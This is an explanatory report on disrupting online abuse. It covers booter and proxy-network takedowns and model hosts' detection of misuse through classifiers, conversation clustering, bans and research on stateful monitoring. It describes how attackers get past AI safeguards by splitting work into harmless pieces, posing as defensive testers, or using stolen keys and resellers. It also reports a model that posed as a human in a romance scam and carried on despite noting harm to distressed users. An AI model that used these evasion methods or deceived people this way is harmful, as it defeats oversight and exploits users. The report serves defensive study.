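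An earlier wave of website seizures in 2018 had a similar result. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes a booter that had registered a spare domain in advance and was among the million most visited websites three days after losing its old domain. The seizures also left the misconfigured servers in place for other booters to use.

Some effects do not appear in the attack counts. After the two waves, forum users spoke more about the risk of arrest and less often claimed that booters were legal. Some owners quit, including one who put the source code up for sale and another who advertised for programming work. Earlier, between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency had spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people who searched for DDoS services that such services were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while those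 on other countries kept rising, but the effect faded soon after the adverts ended. A search engine could already identify people looking for a booter, so the agency did not need to find the booters themselves.

*Taking Down Booters*, published on Light Blue Touchpaper, suggests that the police should aim to keep the booter market unstable, so that only committed criminals bother with it. In April 2026 the police seized 53 more domains and emailed 75,000 people to ask them to stop, according to headlines collected by the security company Aviatrix.

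### Networks that rent out household connections

In 2026 the largest takedowns targeted residential proxy networks, which rent out household internet connections. A customer's traffic passes through somebody's television box or phone and appears to come from that home. Some owners agree to this for payment, but many don't know it is happening. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Spur, a company that tracks these networks, had counted 250 million different internet addresses in 90 days.

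Proxies weaken the signals that email providers and banks take from a sender's or customer's IP address. Lumen found the unprotected files of a card thief in Vietnam, with more than 2,000 rows of stolen card details. The thief's scripts checked each proxy address against a commercial fraud score and discarded those with a bad record. They then looked for addresses in the cardholder's state, so that a purchase with a Texan's card would seem to come from Texas. An online shop that blocked such an address would also block the family living there.

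IPIDEA was perhaps the largest of these networks. In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 threat groups using it, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. SC Media reports that several companies worked together to disrupt it later that month. Google took legal action against IPIDEA's domains and made Android remove apps containing its software, Cloudflare interfered with its domain lookups, and Spur and Lumen supplied research.

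IPIDEA was running again within hours, but Lumen found that its traffic fell by about a third and the number of its victims by about a quarter, and that both stayed down for months. By early July, IPIDEA was larger than before the disruption. The disruption also shrank NetNut's botnet, Popa, by about 15%, and Popa never fully recovered. Kookeey, another large network, did not shrink.

IPIDEA could recover so quickly partly because these companies trade with each other. Google observed that when a proxy company loses its own devices, it starts buying capacity from competitors and reselling it. According to Lumen, a company with 500,000 hijacked devices can offer its customers five million this way.

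The action against NetNut on 2 July 2026 let researchers test directly what happens to the devices. Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) reports that the FBI seized hundreds of domains with help from Google, Lumen and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks botnets. Layer3 Intel, which monitors proxy networks, saw NetNut's hourly count of addresses fall from 1.27 million to almost nothing by 5 July. It then looked for the same addresses on rival networks.

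Within two weeks, 79% of the addresses NetNut used in its last two days turned up on other networks. Layer3 Intel repeated the calculation for early June, before any takedown, and got 86%. Most of the addresses had therefore already been available through several networks. The takedown removed about 1.06 million of the 33 million addresses from NetNut's last month, or 3%, beyond those that normal turnover would have removed.

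This measurement is better than those in most announcements because it includes a comparison with an ordinary month. But it uses only one such month, and it counts addresses instead of devices, so an address that reappears may by then belong to a different household. Layer3 Intel also uses the figures to argue that Google picks its targets to protect its search results from automated copying. The counts do not prove this, though they could be accurate even if the argument is wrong.

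The action against XCPE in late October aimed further up the supply chain. The manufacturer, Videostrong, had sold access to its customers' boxes to proxy companies and advertising fraudsters. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) explains that the boxes had passed Google's certification because they loaded the malware only when a buyer first switched them on. Google has closed that gap and cut ties with Videostrong. It also targeted the domains that Videostrong's criminal customers used, and estimates in *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) that this will cut off at least 10 million more devices. As of early December, it is too soon to know how many will stay cut off.

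Sometimes publishing findings about a botnet is enough to weaken it. In January 2026 the start-up Synthient showed that a botnet called Kimwolf was spreading through a security flaw in residential proxy networks. According to Krebs on Security, dozens of proxy companies then fixed the flaw, and Kimwolf broke into smaller pieces whose attacks were much easier to handle.

### Seeing a botnet and being able to stop it

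Stopping a botnet takes powers held by many organisations, unlike filtering email or refusing a card payment. Lumen had years of data on proxy botnets but could not seize domains that other companies controlled. The FBI could seize them but needed industry's help to find them. Only Google could make millions of Android devices disable the proxy apps.

Coordinating a seizure takes time. Three security companies published their evidence against NetNut on 19 June, and the seizure followed 13 days later, which is fast for a case involving a listed company and the police. But a booter's owner can register a new domain and have the website running in an hour or two.

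Takedowns also show criminals which operators cooperate with the police. American registrars handled 88% of the booter domains seized in the first wave and 69% in the second, although the second wave included only 13 domains. Lumma, which had hidden most of its servers behind Cloudflare, moved much of its business to Russian hosting companies after its takedown. A month after the action against IPIDEA, another proxy network, G3Proxy, moved its control servers from mainly American addresses to entirely Chinese ones, where American courts have little power. But the hijacked devices remain in their owners' homes, and Lumen can still see those that connect to the new servers through its network.

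## Model hosts: what they can read and what they have caught

A model host can cut off an attacker without a court order or another company's help, because it controls the accounts and usually the computers. It can also read the attacker's instructions. Lumen sees that a router has contacted a suspicious server, and a card network sees an amount and a type of shop, but a model host may see a customer ask for a program that steals passwords, complain that it doesn't work, and then request a progress report for his manager. However, the host has to find him among a great many people who want code and reports for honest reasons, and it seldom learns what anyone did with the answers.

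### From a flagged request to a closed account

Hosts check requests automatically as they arrive. A classifier, often a smaller model trained to recognise one kind of content, scores the request and sometimes the answer. Depending on the score, the host can block the exchange, pass it to a weaker model, or let it through and keep a note. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. The research appeared to be civilian, but it was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic's staff investigated further.

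Classifiers work best on the subjects they were designed to catch. A researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals used only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Two projects to redesign toxins by computer went largely unhindered. Anthropic had meant to leave such work largely unblocked, because the same methods can produce painkillers.

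Customers can also get past a classifier by dividing up the work. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building malware, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group returned with the project split into harmless-looking pieces. Engineers in northern Yemen spread their work on a guided rocket over many sessions, so no single session showed what the software was for. A request to tune a flight controller could come from a hobbyist, and only someone who compares the sessions can see that this work was for a weapon.

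The host can also see account details beyond the content, such as the email address, payment card and connection. One account used to draft a grant application on poxviruses had a randomly generated email address that its owner had created shortly before using it. The account connected through anonymising servers, including some used by a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. Its owner turned out to be reselling access to more than a dozen customers. Many honest people also hide their connections, so these signals are most useful in combination.

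Investigators sometimes start from the customer instead of the request. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. This narrowed a large volume of traffic to few enough projects for specialists to read. Most were ordinary civilian science, which confirmed that an institution's name is weak evidence of a weapons programme. An unspecified number had notable potential for both civilian and military use. Anthropic could count only the efforts it could connect to an institution, so it is unclear how many others had hidden the connection better.

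### Summaries of millions of conversations

All these methods require the host to know roughly what it is looking for. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system meant to find patterns nobody had thought to search for, without staff reading private conversations. A model summarised each conversation and noted features such as its topic and language. Software turned the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar conversations getting similar numbers, and used these to group the conversations. A model then gave each group a title and description, leaving out private details, and arranged the groups in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. Clio discarded groups with too few conversations or users.

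Anthropic's researchers tested Clio on thousands of artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also found a network of accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines. The individual conversations looked harmless, but the similarities between accounts exposed the network. Like Facebook's SynchroTrap, Clio detects abuse by grouping similar activity, but it compares the meaning of requests instead of their timing. Both will miss a careful attacker who works alone.

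In February 2025 Anthropic added hierarchical summarisation, which it developed for models that can operate a computer. One model summarises each session, and another summarises those summaries to look for harm that is visible only across many sessions. For example, a single click on an advert is harmless, but thousands of sessions that only click on adverts may be defrauding the advertiser. Anthropic credited both Clio and hierarchical summarisation when it exposed a commercial influence operation that spring. It has since used Clio to study how people use AI at work.

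### Investigators, bans and warnings

People take over once something looks suspicious. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic says leads come from its detection tools, enforcement staff, partner companies and public sources. Investigators read the activity, try to identify who is behind it, close the accounts and use the findings to improve the classifiers. They may also warn governments, victims and other companies.

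A warning from OpenAI led Anthropic to discover a political campaign in Kenya. OpenAI had reported someone who kept returning to its service after being banned, and Anthropic found a user who had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets praising a minister. Each host had seen only its own share of the work, and neither could have followed the customer to the other's service without help.

A ban ends access to one account, and the customer may open another. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also blocked new registrations when it closed the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, in 2026. Even a permanent ban cannot undo work that the customer already has. By the time Anthropic banned the engineers in Yemen, they had built simulation software that ran without Claude. They had also test-fired a rocket, which appears to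 have failed, and had returned to Claude within hours to ask why.

### Cloud companies and zero data retention

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to other developers' models, and the cloud company is then usually the host. In 2025 Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting models, stated that the developers could not see customers' requests or the answers. Amazon itself searched for abuse with automated tools. Microsoft itself monitored the OpenAI models it sold through Azure, and by default could store suspicious requests for up to 30 days for its employees to review.

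These arrangements reassure businesses that don't want a model's developer to read their documents, but they can also leave each company seeing only part of an attacker's activity. An attacker who has a ChatGPT account and rents an OpenAI model through Azure is a customer of two companies, and neither can compare all the requests unless they share information. The cloud company may know more about the customer's servers and payments, while the developer may know more about how people misuse its model.

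Hosts have typically kept API requests for up to 30 days under ordinary terms, partly to look for abuse. Under zero data retention, the host keeps none of them, so it can't reread a conversation after a tip, compare it with last month's, or match it with an attack discovered later. Narayanan and Kapoor favoured this kind of retrospective monitoring. The host can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, and it still knows who pays and how much they use. Anthropic's terms in 2025 also let the company keep the classifiers' results for these customers.

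The chikungunya case illustrates the loss. The grant application led Anthropic to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide their requests, but its developers also used Claude for their own programming through accounts outside that service, which Anthropic could read. Anthropic learned that they were building a feature to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. It banned the accounts in May 2026. The developers regained access within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through companies with zero-retention agreements.

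Anthropic concluded that a host can safely offer advanced help with biology only if it knows who its customers are and keeps some data. A hospital or law firm might still want zero retention, because its documents are confidential and a host can leak what it stores. A host could ask customers to give up zero retention only for the riskiest subjects, which would leave most customers unaffected, but someone would have to decide which subjects those are.

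### A romance in 2.36 million messages

In 2026, Anthropic uncovered a dating-app network run by a Chinese studio. The studio promised its customers real people, but Claude played the person in about three-quarters of the profiles. The rest belonged to people the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. These workers convinced suspicious customers that the app was real, and another company's model suggested replies for them to tap.

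Over two weeks in April, the 4,700 personas sent about 170,000 messages a day. If 25,000 people received them, each got nearly 100 over the two weeks. Customers had a message quota and paid for more, so every flirtatious reply could bring in money. Claude's instructions were never to admit to being automated and to avoid requests for photos or calls. The studio's software tracked which customers had begun to suspect a bot.

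Claude stayed in character in almost every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few, including when a customer had described a serious illness or acute distress, it identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on. A stricter model might have refused in those cases, but those few refusals would hardly have affected a business with thousands of personas.

Anthropic found the scale unusual, but not the technique. Most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to models, and Anthropic says it often closes such accounts through general checks for account abuse, without needing to know what their users are writing. It also gave the apps' publisher names to Apple and Google, which run the stores, and alerted the other AI companies involved. The studio had set one of its interface controls to become active only while a store was reviewing the app.

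Anthropic has not published the operation's start date or its customers' losses. The app stores and payment companies saw the purchases, so they could estimate the losses, but only the host could tell them which purchases had paid for conversations with an AI.

### Customers who describe what they are doing

Banks and email providers usually have to infer intent from behaviour. Model hosts can often read it in the prompts, because people who use a model for office work have to describe that work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a Cambodian romance scam aimed at young Indonesian men. Some of the scammers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. The scammers also had it compile daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned to him and the sum they hoped to take from him at the end, which they called the "kill"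 value.

Anthropic found similar candour among its users. Three Iranian state propaganda units registered through VPNs with foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly told Claude where they worked. A man in rural Bangladesh who ran a fake news operation through 29 accounts had named his program "fake_news_3.py". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that asked ChatGPT to polish work reports explaining how the network hid its activity.

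The documents users submit can reveal far more than the part of the operation that uses the model. In OpenAI's February case, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user later had it edit status reports, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the organisation ran itself. OpenAI would not have seen those reports if it had closed the account when the model refused.

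The company's more recent investigations also started with AI-written text and led to a larger organisation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, traces AI-generated social media posts to a fake expert institute, supposedly based in Israel, whose website contained copied academic work. In October, OpenAI reported on two more operations, one Iranian and one Russian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. The Russian operation ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know who employed them. Those employees seem to have researched much of what the centre published themselves, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, so a search for AI-written text would not have found their work.

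These examples probably make attackers look more careless than they are, since a careless attacker is easier to catch and makes a better story. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the identity of certain proteins vague in progress reports. A person who is that careful from the first message and doesn't use the model for paperwork may give the host very little to read.

### How long detection takes

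The most famous case so far is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic considered Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security company and breaking the attack into small tasks. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

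Anthropic noticed the attack in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, closed accounts as it found them and notified the organisations affected. It did not publish when the attack began, so we can't calculate how long detection took. The attackers sent thousands of requests, sometimes several a second, which no person could do by hand. That speed should make such an attack easier to notice, but it also lets the attacker get much further before anyone responds.

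Hosts rarely publish both the date misuse began and the date of the ban. Readers can work out some limits on the time between the two for the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, because all the bans took place between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Case | Published dates | Time from misuse to ban |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news websites run by a French advertising agency | Near-identical articles on 11 September 2025 | At least 11 weeks, if Claude wrote those articles |
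| Former editor at a Russian state outlet in Moldova | False claims before the election of 28 September 2025 | At least 9 weeks |
| Activist who broke into European political organisations | Campaign in spring 2026 | Active for a month, on stolen access keys |
| Russian developers of an attack drone swarm | Work began in mid-May 2026 | At most three and a half months |
| Chinese espionage group | Detected in mid-September 2025 | Unknown, plus up to ten days for the response |

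Anthropic says it disrupted the fake news websites before they had built a real audience, although they had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. A propaganda website needs months to find readers, so a host can still act early after thousands of articles have appeared. Break-ins are much quicker. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A host that needs even a day to investigate can stop this group's next attack but not the current one, unless an automatic system intervenes.

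Several of the influence campaigns in the same report drew almost no genuine interest. Early discovery may be one reason, but many such campaigns fail anyway. OpenAI found that some posts generated in a single batch got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, depending mainly on how popular the posting account was.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

The broadest published data come from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which compares the behaviour of 832 accounts with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Anthropic had banned the accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds had used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which takes more skill.

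Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six. Over the year, attackers used AI more after breaking in and less for phishing. The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to danger. The least skilled attackers used about 16 on average, and the most skilled about 20. The Chinese espionage group used 30, similar to many medium-risk attackers, but it got the maximum score because it had linked the steps so that Claude could carry them out with little supervision.

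The rise from 33% to 56% could reflect better detection rather than a change in attackers, because the 832 accounts are only those that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers use a model in each half-year, and that the host at first catches 20% of each group. It bans 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so 33% of the banned accounts are higher risk. If it then catches 51% of the higher-risk attackers and still 20% of the low-risk ones, it bans 255 higher-risk accounts and their share rises to 56%, even though the attackers haven't changed.

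A real change probably still explains at least part of the increase. Models became much better at long technical tasks over that year, and other companies have seen attackers take advantage of this. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own. The fall in phishing is more ambiguous, because attackers may be doing less of it with AI or may have moved it to cheaper models that Anthropic can't see.

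### Malware that AI rebuilds after detection

Once a security product can detect a piece of malware, the attacker has to rewrite it, which has traditionally been slow and expensive enough to give defenders some respite. A Russian-linked espionage group used AI agents to largely automate this work, including placing each new version on a server for the next attack. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted or planned to target, many of them in the Ukrainian government or the drone industry.

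Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because capable attackers can now "at least in theory" get around detections faster than defenders produce them. For example, if defenders need *D* days to recognise a new version of some malware and attackers need *R* days to replace it, the malware goes undetected for *D*/(*D* + *R*) of the time. If *D* is three days and *R* is twelve, that is 20%. If AI cuts *R* to one hour, it rises to about 99%. If defenders also use AI to cut *D* to three hours, it falls to 75%.

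The argument holds for defences that recognise the program itself, but a defence that looks for what the program does, such as copying every saved password, doesn't have to be rebuilt when the code changes. The group also needed more than rewritten code. It broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, redirected guests' connections to its own servers and took over officials' email accounts. Each of these steps leaves traces with other operators, and Microsoft published a report on the hotel method in July 2026. AI agents also registered the group's domains, which saved labour but still left records.

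Because the agents ran on Claude, Anthropic could also see traces of the rewriting, which no model host would have seen if the group had rewritten its code by hand. This helps defenders only if the host notices in time, and an attacker can avoid it by running the agents on a private model. Anthropic did not publish how many times the group rebuilt its malware, how long a rebuild took, or how many attacks succeeded because of the rebuilds. The case shows that the cycle works in practice, but the shift in costs remains a plausible prediction.

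Some malware depends on a hosted model even after it has reached the victim. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes PROMPTSPY, a program that takes control of Android phones. It sends a description of the screen to Google's model Gemini, which replies with the place to tap or swipe. Every infected phone must therefore keep sending requests to the host for as long as the attack lasts. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved, but the program's developers had expected this and could supply it with new Gemini access keys remotely.

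### What the hosts' own reports can prove

The case studies are good evidence that particular kinds of abuse happen and of how they work, and outsiders can check some of them. Security researchers criticised Anthropic's November 2025 account for leaving out technical details, such as server addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. Its September 2026 report includes such details for many cases. In one of those cases, Anthropic banned a commercial surveillance project, and the finding has independent support because the project's features closely matched a company brochure that journalists had described in 2023.

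The reports contain very little information about how common the abuse is. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable ones, not typical misuse. OpenAI had reported disrupting just over 40 networks in the 20 months to October 2025 (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Anthropic's 832 accounts, all banned for cyber activity, were only a subset of those it banned. The two figures aren't comparable because a network can contain many accounts, but both companies clearly ban far more accounts than they describe.

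Readers should be equally careful about missing cases. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. Their stronger safeguards may have driven attackers away, as they did one Chinese AI company that gave up on Fable and turned to models with weaker safeguards. The general public also had no access to Mythos, and Fable had been available for only a few months. Any attackers who did use these models may also have been better at hiding it.

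Model hosts have difficulty measuring harm. OpenAI estimated that the Cambodian romance scam dealt with hundreds of people at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but it based these figures on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and could not verify them. Scammers may exaggerate their results to a supervisor. A bank would know what the victims had paid, but not that the payments were part of one operation.

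Other abuse may never appear in a host's report. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that they had used AI to find the flaw, because their exploit program contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. It did not think they had used Gemini, and it found the program through its wider work on threats, not in Gemini's logs. Google did not identify the model, so it is unclear whether any host could have noticed the abuse.

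The most important missing figure is the miss rate, the share of abuse that a host fails to catch. Outside testers check email providers by sending known spam and counting how much arrives. Investigators could test a host similarly by having a trusted team run a realistic operation from ordinary accounts. The host would have to agree not to warn its staff, and the team would have to avoid causing real harm.

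Outside tips give hosts an easier way to estimate how much abuse they catch, since they already have the necessary records. If journalists, victims and other companies report 40 abusive operations to a host in a year, and the host's own systems had already flagged 10 of them, the host probably catches about a quarter of that kind of abuse. The estimate would be too high if outsiders and the host tend to notice the same clumsy operations, and the host could infer little from it about abuse that never reaches the public. Anthropic explained how it found each of the nine influence campaigns in its September report. Two began with a tip, but Anthropic did not say whether its own systems had flagged either of them before the tip arrived.

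## Abuse spread over many accounts and providers

A model host keeps its records by account. An investigator can look up all the requests sent from an account last month, but can't tell from the account alone who wrote them. One person may control hundreds of accounts or use someone else's, and a reseller may pass many people's requests through a single account. The host may therefore log every request in an operation without knowing that the requests are connected.

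The effect of a ban varies too. It may remove only one of an abuser's hundreds of accounts, cut off an innocent customer whose password was stolen, or end service for a reseller's honest customers along with the criminal.

### Attackers who use a customer's key

An API key is a password that a customer's software sends with every request. The host bills the key's owner and normally assumes that the owner sent the request. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. For a month, the activist used only stolen keys, which their owners had left in software packages that anyone could download. The activist wrote a program to find and test the keys, then switched between them so that the attack traffic mixed with the owners' traffic. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and copied about 140,000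 records from a platform for running political campaigns, including users' political opinions.

Most investigations have to link several accounts to one actor, but here Anthropic had to separate two users of the same account. That is fairly easy if a shop's API key has been used for a year to answer questions about deliveries and is suddenly used to test websites for security flaws. It is harder if the key belongs to a software company, which may ask about servers, logins and security flaws every day, because an attacker's requests could look like the company's own.

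Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic points out that a stolen key can be resold, gives the thief computing that the victim pays for, and makes the victim look responsible.

The owner of a stolen key has a reason to notice the abuse, because the requests appear on the bill. But the bill may show only that the company used the model more than last month, whereas a credit card statement would name an unfamiliar shop. Once someone notices, the host can cancel the key without closing the customer's account, though this may not stop the abuse for long. In one scheme, criminals offered cheap access to several AI models and got visitors to install a fake program, which kept sending the criminals each victim's new logins after the old ones stopped working.

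### Resellers that hide their customers

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, so people there who want Claude often buy it from proxy resellers. These businesses open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and sell access through those accounts and stolen API keys. Many also connect through residential proxy networks, so that the accounts seem to belong to people in other countries. The host sees the reseller's accounts, but each account may carry requests from many customers, and one customer's requests may arrive through several accounts.

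Buyers can't be sure what they are getting either. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations as training data.

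An intermediary that hides a customer's identity still has to pass on the customer's request. Anthropic found that two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. Anthropic could therefore read the work of people who had deliberately chosen a Chinese model. One of these people was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and was analysing camera footage of a single person's movements.

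### Alibaba's two pools of accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic objects to companies that do it covertly with Claude, and says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February 2026. In the largest campaign, it counted over 151 million exchanges between Claude and accounts linked to Alibaba from May to July.

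Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts, which used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Xiaomi, so several companies seem to have used the same resellers.

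*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already complained to US senators in June about nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) dates those exchanges from 22 April to 5 June. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. Otherwise, Anthropic had missed much of the campaign while it was going on.

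Anthropic is the only source for these totals, and it competes with the companies it accuses. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote the expert Tian Feng, who attributes the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well. He is right that distillation is common in the industry, but that does not answer the claim about fake accounts. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper's questions when the article appeared.

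If the counts are roughly right, the average per account shows why a limit on each account would not have been enough.

| Campaign | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
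| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The averages understate how busy accounts were while active, since many probably operated for only part of the period. Even so, a programmer using an AI coding tool can easily send more than 26 requests a day, and six a day would not stand out anywhere. Individual accounts would have looked unusual only on the busiest day.

Anthropic could still detect the campaign because the accounts resembled each other. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, to make Claude write out its reasoning in a form suitable for training. Such repetition is easy to see in pooled traffic and hard to avoid for a company that needs millions of similar answers. Anthropic could also name which of Alibaba's Qwen models it believes were trained on the results.

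Stopping the campaign was much harder than detecting it. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one at a time. This gives the attacker less chance to learn which accounts Anthropic has recognised, but the accounts keep working while investigators trace them. Anthropic also now has Claude give a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes stolen conversations less useful for training, however many accounts the attacker has.

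It also helps with conversations that the host could never have flagged. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from apps and services that ordinary people used to access Claude. Those people were asking questions for their own reasons, so nothing in their requests showed that anyone would train a model on the answers.

### Research on linking requests

Distillation takes millions of requests, but a criminal who wants help with one attack may need only a few dozen. If no single request looks harmful, the host has to judge them together, and researchers have tested several ways of doing so.

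Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compared checking each request separately with keeping a short record of each user's most suspicious requests. With the record, one classifier ranked a random abusive user above a random innocent one 86% of the time, compared with 71% when it judged requests one by one. False alarms still rose sharply when harmful requests were rare among a user's traffic. The method also assumes that a user keeps the same account.

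*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a system that tracks what the model has given each user and ignores what users say they want. Experts first list the components of a known kind of harm, such as a phishing operation. The system adds any components a conversation produces to a permanent record for that user, and flags the user once the record is complete enough. Harmless conversations add nothing to the record, so they can't dilute it. In a test with 336 scenarios, the system caught 75.0% of the harmful ones, while a detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6%.

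The test set was balanced between harmful and harmless cases, which makes any detector look more practical than it would be at a real host. The published scores imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the harmless cases. If one user in 10,000 were abusive, that would mean about 470 false alarms for every abuser caught. The error rate on real traffic might be much lower, since some of the harmless cases were failed attacks, which look more suspicious than ordinary use. Isak and Dressman also assume that the attacker uses only one user ID, and suggest using payment details, device characteristics and IP addresses to link multiple IDs.

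A third system, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), does compare different users. It groups similar requests from all accounts as they arrive. When enough moderately suspicious requests collect in one group, a language model reads them together. About 99% of traffic never reaches this slower step. In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system detected 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for the best ordinary monitor at the same false-positive rate of 1.47%. The advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew, and a real host would have far more harmless traffic than the test did.

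The researchers then had six people attack the monitor for two months, with full knowledge of how it worked. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. When they changed IDs, they tended to reuse variations of earlier attempts, which helped the monitor recognise them. Facebook's SynchroTrap benefited from a similar habit among people who ran fake accounts. Inventing a new approach for every account takes effort, although AI may reduce that effort.

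### A proof about accounts that nobody can link

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on what any such system can do. Suppose three accounts each ask a model for something ordinary. They might belong to three strangers, or one person might control all three and combine the answers into something harmful. If the requests, times and account details are identical in both cases, any rule based on them must make the same decisions in both. A better classifier would not help, because the host can't see what happens to the answers after they leave it.

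The host can therefore protect itself only by refusing some innocent people. For an attacker who gets one try at each request, the lowest success rate that any defence can guarantee is

attack success = 1 − *B*/*D*

where *B* is the number of innocent requests the host is prepared to refuse, and *D* is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack. (If *B* exceeds *D*, the success rate is zero.) Suppose an attacker needs several answers, and 50 innocent users want the least popular of them. To be sure of stopping the attack, the host has to refuse all 50 as well as the attacker. If it is willing to refuse only five on average, the attack succeeds 90% of the time.

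*D* depends heavily on whether the host recognises the innocent users. Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same abilities. When every innocent user came through a new account, the host had to refuse 17.5% of the innocent requests to stop all the attacks. When innocent users came back repeatedly in groups that the host recognised, it had to refuse only 0.8%, because it could trust familiar accounts and refuse new ones.

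Retries remove most of this benefit. If the host may refuse at most 1% of innocent requests, attacks in the favourable case succeed 37% of the time when the attacker can try everything twice, and 92% of the time when the attacker can try everything 16 times. Each refusal helps the attacker work out which requests get through, but the host doesn't find out whether it refused an attacker or a student.

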